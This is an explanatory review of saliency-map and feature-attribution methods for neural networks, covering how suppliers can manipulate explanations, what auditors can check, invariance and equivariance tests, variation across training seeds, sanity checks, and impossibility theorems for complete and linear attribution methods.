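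Wang and colleagues advise using several methods that differ from each other as much as possible. LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, but a biased model can mislead them too, by recognising the unrealistic altered inputs they create and giving unbiased answers to those. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on the COMPAS data in *SHLIME*. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a single model could mislead every kind of method at once.

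### Class scores and probabilities

The manipulations so far rely on inputs that don't occur in the data. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, point to a gap that exists even for networks with equal probabilities on every possible input. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose that the scores for two classes are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Adding $10\,x_2$ to both gives

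$$x_1 + 10\,x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 11\,x_2,$$

whose difference is still $x_1 - x_2$. No probability changes anywhere, but the gradient of the first score changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 10)$. A method that explains one score thus includes something that has no effect on the decision.

To fix this problem, Piland and colleagues subtract the average score of all other classes from the score of the class being explained, then apply Grad-CAM to the result. Anything added equally to every score cancels out. On unaltered ImageNet networks, the new maps are almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

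They tested it on networks altered to highlight the edges of images. The table shows the mean squared difference between the maps of the original and altered networks, averaged over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more resistance. Grad-CAM++ is an existing variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position in the grid separately.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
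|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Grad-CAM with score difference | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM++ with score difference | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

The repair helps Grad-CAM a lot on three networks and not at all on ConvNeXt. It barely improves on Grad-CAM++, which was already resistant on the same three networks. The abstract's claim that the new methods "are not susceptible to passive fooling" is therefore too strong. The main text also gives no accuracy for the altered ImageNet networks, so part of the change in the maps could come from a change in the predictions.

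Explaining the difference between the two scores protects only against additions common to all classes. In the example, if $x_2$ is 0 in all the data, a developer can add $10\,x_2$ to just one score. The probabilities for the data stay the same, but the gradient of the difference changes. Projection addresses this manipulation, which relies on a direction in which the data don't vary.

### When the supplier has an interest in the explanation

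Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the problem remains even if nobody tampers with a network. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants a correct explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. For example, a company and the doctors who help it develop a tool for detecting skin cancer both want to find the tool's mistakes. But a bank that has rejected a loan applicant would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use to contest the decision.

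The argument starts with why people want explanations. An applicant might use one to challenge the decision or to do better next time, and both uses require the explanation to be true. An explanation can also create trust, but only if people can test it and the supplier expects a long relationship with them, and so would lose by being caught giving a false one. A rejected applicant usually receives a single explanation and cannot test it.

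The next step is that a complex model has no unique true explanation against which to check the one supplied. Bordt and colleagues list four things the supplier can choose:

- the explanation method
- the method's parameters
- the exact shape of the boundary between acceptance and rejection
- the reference data, if the method uses any

In one illustration, four methods explain the same prediction, which a model made from a person's census data, but they disagree about which feature matters most. A supplier can compute all four explanations and hand over the most convenient one. The recipient could hardly call it false, because it would be a correct output of a published method.

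The choice of reference point alone can hide a model's reliance on a feature. If a bank always compares an applicant with a reference applicant of the same age, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's loan example, age scores zero however strongly the model discriminates by age. An applicant who suspects age discrimination then learns nothing about it from the explanation, even though the bank hasn't lied or altered the network.

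Bordt and colleagues studied tabular data and mainly discuss LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Their legal analysis concerns European data protection law and the AI Act, which was then a draft. They conclude that, in adversarial settings, explanations computed after the fact can't provide the transparency lawmakers want. If a society won't accept any discretion by the supplier, they argue, it should require models that people can understand directly.

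Suppliers shouldn't get to choose which question an explanation answers just because several questions have different correct answers. A regulator can remove most of this ambiguity by specifying the method, its parameters and the comparison, since the network and the input then determine the scores. For example, a rule could require a bank to explain each rejection relative to a typical approved applicant of a different age. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. Disclosure alone doesn't stop a supplier from picking a favourable comparison, but it lets others see the choice and ask for a different one.

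This reply covers the method, the parameters and the reference data, but the supplier still chooses the shape of the model. That freedom may even become more useful, because a supplier who knows which method the regulator will apply can build a network that produces misleading explanations under it. An auditor could respond by choosing the methods only after receiving the network. These should include methods that aren't gradient-based, since a single altered network in the 42 experiment produced misleading explanations under three gradient-based methods.

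### What access to the model would change

How much an auditor can check depends on what the supplier provides. With only the explanation, an auditor can check little more than whether it is consistent with the decision. If the auditor can also submit inputs and see the outputs, the loan model's discrimination is easy to find. Changing an applicant's gender from man to woman, with the same income and taxes, lowers the score by 1.8 with or without the manipulation. Both versions of the applicant are realistic, so the supplier can't make the model handle the test differently without also changing how it scores real people.

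Bordt and colleagues anticipate this kind of test and say it makes the explanation redundant, since one could examine the decisions directly. Their argument is convincing for a short list of protected features, but a photograph can be changed in too many ways to test them all. A saliency map can help one choose which changes to try first, and removing the highlighted region then tests whether it matters to the prediction. Piland and colleagues reject pixel-removal tests as a measure of how much a manipulation has changed a map, but Heo and colleagues' results show that such tests can detect a false map.

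Access to the weights lets the auditor compute maps with any method and reference point, so the supplier can no longer select a convenient one. But this access doesn't necessarily reveal that someone has manipulated the network, because the misleading gradient is the network's actual gradient, and computing it again gives the same result. Wang and colleagues describe how to merge the weights of their two networks so that the combination is hard to recognise. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an altered ResNet50, and neither its accuracy nor its maps revealed the manipulation.

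The training data would help more, because an auditor could use them to estimate the data manifold and project the maps onto it. The auditor could also train a new network on the same data and compare its maps with the supplier's. A large difference would justify further questions but wouldn't prove tampering, since the parts of the maps that point away from the data depend largely on chance even when nobody has tampered with the network.

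## Which changes should alter an explanation and which should not

An auditor who retrains a network and gets a different saliency map needs to know whether the difference means anything. Some changes should leave the map unchanged, and others should alter it in a particular way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) study changes such as moving an object, which should move the map too. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand retrain networks from different random starting weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, which should destroy the explanation.

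The table compares these changes with the ones discussed so far.

| Change | What the map should do | Who proposed the rule | Methods that obey it | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the network without changing its function | Stay the same | Sundararajan and colleagues | Gradient map, gradient times input, integrated gradients | Networks that agree on all real data but not elsewhere |
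| Re-coding the input by a constant shift | Stay the same if the comparison does | Kindermans and colleagues | Gradient map, PatternAttribution, integrated gradients if the reference point moves too | Methods with a fixed zero point, such as gradient times input |
| Applying a symmetry of the network, such as moving an object | Move with the input | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Gradient map, integrated gradients with a uniform reference point | A network that is only nearly symmetric |
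| Changing the image slightly while the output stays the same | Stay similar, if the map should tell the reader about the patient or object | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | None in general, though smoothing helps | A fragile network whose sensitivity really jumps |
| Retraining with another random seed | Stay similar if it should describe the data, but reflect any difference between the networks if it should describe one network | Woerl and colleagues | None reliably, though Grad-CAM at the last layer varies least | Two features that carry the same information |
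| Randomising the weights | Change | Adebayo and colleagues | Gradient map and, by most measures, Grad-CAM | A task where even a random network highlights the right object |

### When the map should move

A symmetry is a reversible transformation that leaves the information in the input unchanged, such as moving a picture one pixel to the right. Let $\rho_g x$ be the input $x$ after the symmetry $g$. A network is invariant under a group $G$ of symmetries if $f(\rho_g x) = f(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every $x$. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that a faithful saliency map $e$ of such a network must be equivariant:

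$$e(\rho_g x) = \rho_g\, e(x).$$

One published example is a network that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG), wherever in the heartbeat cycle the recording starts. If the recording starts later, the stretch highlighted by a saliency map should shift by the same amount. But an explanation that lists the most influential training examples should not change.

They measure how closely a map follows the input with a score that averages over the group:

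$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(e(\rho_g x),\; \rho_g\, e(x)\big).$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are equal up to a positive factor, so a map that moves correctly but doubles in strength still scores 1. For explanations that should not change, the corresponding invariance score compares $e(\rho_g x)$ with $e(x)$.

A ring of four pixels, in which the fourth is next to the first, is enough to work through a case. Let the function multiply each pixel by its right-hand neighbour and add up the products:

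$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_1.$$

The object consists of a pixel of brightness 1 followed by one of brightness 2. The output is 2 wherever the object is.

| Image | Gradient map | Integrated gradients, black reference point | Integrated gradients, reference point (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 1.5, 1, 0) |

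The gradient map and the map with the black reference point both move one place to the right with the object. The map in the last column should have changed to $(0, 0, 2, 0)$, but its reference point has a bright pixel that stays where it is. The cosine similarity between the actual map and the correct one is 0.53, and the average over all four positions of the object, including the original one, is 0.67. Completeness holds because the scores always add up to 2.

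Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that integrated gradients and gradient times input are equivariant under two conditions:

1. The symmetry only rearranges the input values.
2. It leaves the reference point unchanged.

The difference between the image and the reference point is then rearranged in the same way as every gradient along the path, and so is their product. The conditions cover shifts by whole pixels if the picture wraps around at the edges, but not a 45-degree rotation, which has to blend neighbouring pixels. The gradient map has no reference point, so for it the symmetry only has to preserve lengths and angles.

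The experiments used networks from the literature with built-in symmetries. Shifting the input did not change the output of the convolutional networks for ECGs and clothing images. Other networks gave the same output regardless of the order of the atoms in a molecule, the points in a three-dimensional shape or the words in a film review. Molecules and shapes have far too many orderings to test them all, so the experiments used 50 random orderings for each example.

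Gradient SHAP and feature permutation consistently failed. Gradient SHAP is a variant of integrated gradients with randomly drawn reference points, and feature permutation replaces feature values with randomly drawn ones. In one case, the network gave a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the Gradient SHAP map did not simply shift without otherwise changing, as it should have.

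Part of this failure may be sampling noise, as with LIME and SHAP in the stability tests, which averaging over many draws removes. The average is equivariant if the reference points are equally likely to occur in any position. Uniform noise meets this condition, but training photographs with the object in the middle do not. Training images passed both constant-shift tests, so a reference point that meets one requirement may violate another.

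One can also repair a method by averaging its explanations over all symmetries. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend this for explanations that should stay the same. For a saliency map, one has to move each map back before averaging:

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \rho_g^{-1}\, e(\rho_g x).$$

Without the step back, the maps with a black reference point in the ring example would average to 0.5 for every pixel, and the object would disappear. With it, the faulty reference point $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ gives $(1, 1.375, -0.25, -0.125)$ for the first image. This map moves correctly and is the average over four reference points, each with the bright pixel in a different place. The repair makes the map consistent, but comparing the image with these reference points is still odd.

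Many image networks are only nearly symmetric under shifts, often because they turn the last grid of values into a list and give each position its own weights. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained such networks on randomly shifted images. This made the predictions almost invariant, but the saliency maps followed the shifts much less well. They also tracked another network during training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradient lost its equivariance.

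This can happen because two nearly equal functions can have very different slopes, as with the small, steep sine wave that redirected a text model's explanations. If a gradient map for such a network doesn't move with the object, it may correctly reflect that the network's sensitivity depends on the object's position. A low score therefore counts against the method only if the network is exactly symmetric. Crabbé and van der Schaar likewise warn that a method that does well on an exactly symmetric network may not do well on a nearly symmetric one.

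### Retraining with another random seed

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 ResNet18 networks on ImageNette that differed only in these random choices. Their accuracies ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent, but their gradient maps for the same photograph could highlight almost entirely different areas. To measure the variation, they computed the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score across networks, and took the ratio of their lengths:

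$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}.$$

Below 1, the variation between networks is larger than what they have in common. The table gives the averages for ImageNette.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
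| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Grad-CAM has an advantage in this comparison because its scores are never negative. When unrelated maps have both positive and negative scores, the scores cancel in the average and the ratio is near 0. If their scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, which gives a ratio of 1.73. Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, gave a similar ranking on four photographs, but the size of Grad-CAM's lead is uncertain.

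Differences in starting weights are only one cause of the variation. In a separate comparison, giving all networks the same starting weights raised the ratio for gradient maps only from 0.694 to 0.830. Variation also decreased with network width and increased with depth. The most consistent maps came from very simple linear networks, for which training has a single best solution.

Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the map should describe. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the data. One network learns $f(x) = x_1$ and another learns $f(x) = x_2$. Their predictions agree on all the data, but their gradient maps are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both maps describe their networks correctly, because each network ignores one of the pixels. If half of all training runs end in each solution, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, although no single map contains noise.

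A researcher may instead train a classifier on tissue images to find out what predicts a tumour's growth. The network is then only a tool, and either map alone would hide the fact that both pixels carry the information. Woerl and colleagues have this use in mind when they call the variation noise. They state that it shows only that the maps must sometimes be incomplete, not that they are wrong. After viewing many maps in sequence, they had the impression that the networks partly focused on different features of the same class, and that the maps also contained background noise. Some of that noise may come from slopes in off-manifold directions, which the data do not determine.

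Their remedy is to average the maps of many networks, and averaging 30 of them improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5. In the example, the average approaches $(0.5, 0.5)$, which answers the researcher's question but describes neither network. It is the map of a combined model that averages the networks' outputs, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the same is true of integrated gradients with a fixed reference point. Someone who wants a stable map that also matches the predictions can therefore deploy the combined model. It also helps to show the standard deviations, because networks that all use both pixels equally could also produce an average of $(0.5, 0.5)$.

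*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this conflict by proving that when features vary together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. In the example, a faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for one network and $x_2$ first for the other, so it can't be stable under retraining. Declaring a tie is stable but incomplete, because it leaves the two features unranked. Even a perfect attribution method would not remove this disagreement between seeds.

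### Changes that must alter the map

A blank map, which gives every pixel of every image the same score, passes every test that requires a map to stay the same, and it also passes the symmetry test. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks outlines. The filter uses neither the network nor the training data, but its output looks much like some saliency maps.

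"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compares the saliency maps at each stage with the original. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

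Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, didn't change in the first test even when all the weights were random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such methods can't help find faults in a network.

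Grad-CAM's result depends on how similarity is measured. Its maps for Inception v3, a photograph classifier, were about as similar before and after randomisation as those of the two failing methods when compared by structural similarity. The reviews published with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (NIPS 2018) raise further doubts. One reviewer noticed that the combined method's maps in the submitted version looked identical, pixel for pixel, to those of guided backpropagation, which should not happen. Another questioned the test with shuffled labels, because the features that help a network memorise an image may be the same ones that help classify it.

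Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already explained much of this in a reply to an earlier workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black reference point they all score zero in every network. Suppose a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the other scores are positive and unrelated. For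 a large image, the rank correlation is then approximately

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

With $z = 0.8$ this is 0.98, so two unrelated maps appear almost identical. Sundararajan and Taly therefore compared only the pixels that are not black. When they ignored signs, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It stayed above zero because both maps are multiplied by the same pixel values, and two random score vectors multiplied by the same image have a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero.

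This shows that integrated gradients scores do depend on the weights. The reply covers only one method and one dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly say it does not show that the method is trustworthy. It also does not help someone who sees the same bird before and after the weights change, in a heatmap that does not distinguish positive from negative scores. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that the display needs more work. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours would be a start.

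Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer a different defense of guided backpropagation. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The maps for the two networks are then similar even if the method describes both correctly.

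To avoid this, they designed tasks that require a trained network to use different parts of the image. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to classify each image as complete or incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In a third, they put two photographs together, only one of which determined the label. In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained network differed clearly from those for a random network. In the last two, these maps highlighted the object relevant to the task, as did gradient maps.

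These experiments disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. But a user with an ordinary photograph of a single object still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also compare the maps by eye and show only a few examples. They conclude more broadly that passing the test means little, since both good and mediocre methods can pass.

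Researchers still use the weight randomisation test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of a new type of vision transformer changes its saliency maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could depend on the weights and still be wrong.

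A method can pass all these tests without distinguishing one pixel from another. One artificial example takes the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference point, and divides it equally among all pixels. The scores satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, stay the same under a constant shift of the input if the reference point moves too, and stay nearly the same when the output does. They follow symmetries if the reference point does not depend on position, and they change when someone randomises the weights, because the output changes. Excluding this method requires a further rule that a feature with no effect on the output must score zero, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists among the standard axioms.

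### What complete and linear methods cannot show

Even methods that meet such requirements may fail to answer a user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for a reference input, or its average output over a reference distribution. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same score as it would for $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

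The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature varies within a certain range around its current value. There are two candidate answers, A and B, for example "it rises" and "it falls". The user may apply any decision rule to the feature's scores, including a random one. Let $p_A$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all models for which A is true, and $p_B$ the same for B. The theorem is that

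$$p_A + p_B \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no rule has a better worst case than guessing. Besides completeness and linearity, the result has three conditions:

- The reference inputs include values of the feature outside the range in question.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
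- The user relies only on the scores and has no other information about the model.

A model with one feature shows why. The current value is 2, the range is 1 to 3, and the reference point is 0. Consider these two models:

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & x < 1\\ x - 2 & x \ge 1\end{cases} \qquad\qquad B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x - 1 & x < 1\\ 2 - x & x \ge 1\end{cases}$$

Within the range, $A$ rises and $B$ falls, but both return 0 at the current value and −1 at the reference point, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Models that behave identically within the range can also get different scores. If $A$ returned $5 - 6x$ below 1, its behaviour within the range would not change, but the score would be −5. The proof likewise changes the model outside the range to produce any desired score for any behaviour within it. Linearity extends the proof to models with many features.

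The score of 1 is still correct as a contribution, since the output is 1 higher than at the reference point. But the theorem shows that one can't infer from it how a further change in the feature would affect the output. Raising a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and the output may depend on a feature whose score is zero. The gradient, which is 1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$, does show the effect of a further change, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes. They add that complete and linear methods can't even approximately satisfy weak dependence, which strengthens Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result.

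A worst case need not be typical, so they also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image collections. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its full range. The tasks included predicting whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output more, and whether the output would vary unusually strongly. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result counts less against these methods because the features were single pixels, and people usually read a saliency map by regions.

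The paper's theorem concerns what a user can learn from the scores of an attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. These two properties are compatible, as integrated gradients shows. Sarpong and Commey misstate the result when they summarise the paper as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

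When a user has a precise question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They assume a limit on how fast the output can change and ask whether moving a feature by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, about five random trials give a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect for a single feature. The required number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark.

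### Choosing a method or choosing a question

One response to these results is to keep looking for a method that satisfies the right axioms. A method that satisfies an axiom does so for every network and every input, which no experiment can guarantee. Maps would also be easier to compare if everyone used the same method. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows formally that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so they narrow the choice of method.

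But models $A$ and $B$ show that agreement between methods that obey the same axioms is weak evidence that they answer the user's question. No single set of axioms suits every purpose, either. A developer looking for faults in a particular network needs a map that changes whenever the network does, whereas the tumour researcher wants one that stays the same after retraining.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise defining the task first. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar position from the mathematics, because they find no attribution method that is free of assumptions. Their checklist asks researchers to report five choices, where they apply:

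- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference point or distribution
- the path from the reference to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME
- the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method such as LRP passes back through the network

A hospital that uses integrated gradients to make a saliency map of a patient's retinal scan might report that the reference point was the average of 500 healthy scans, processed like the patient's, and that the path between the reference point and the patient's scan was a straight line. A reader would also need to know which output the map explains, whether the display distinguishes positive from negative attributions, and whether the map comes from one network or is an average over several.

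However, some disputes between methods are about correctness rather than preference. If someone asks how a particular network responds to small changes in each pixel, guided backpropagation gives the wrong answer, even when the user documents it fully, because its scores are not the derivatives of the output.

The two positions are compatible if the question an explanation must answer determines the axioms. The developer's question about small changes requires implementation invariance and dependence on the weights, and the gradient map satisfies both. The question "Why is this patient's risk higher than that of a typical healthy person?" requires completeness and a reference point that moves with the data. Integrated gradients meets both, but other methods do too, so the hospital would still have to choose one and report which.
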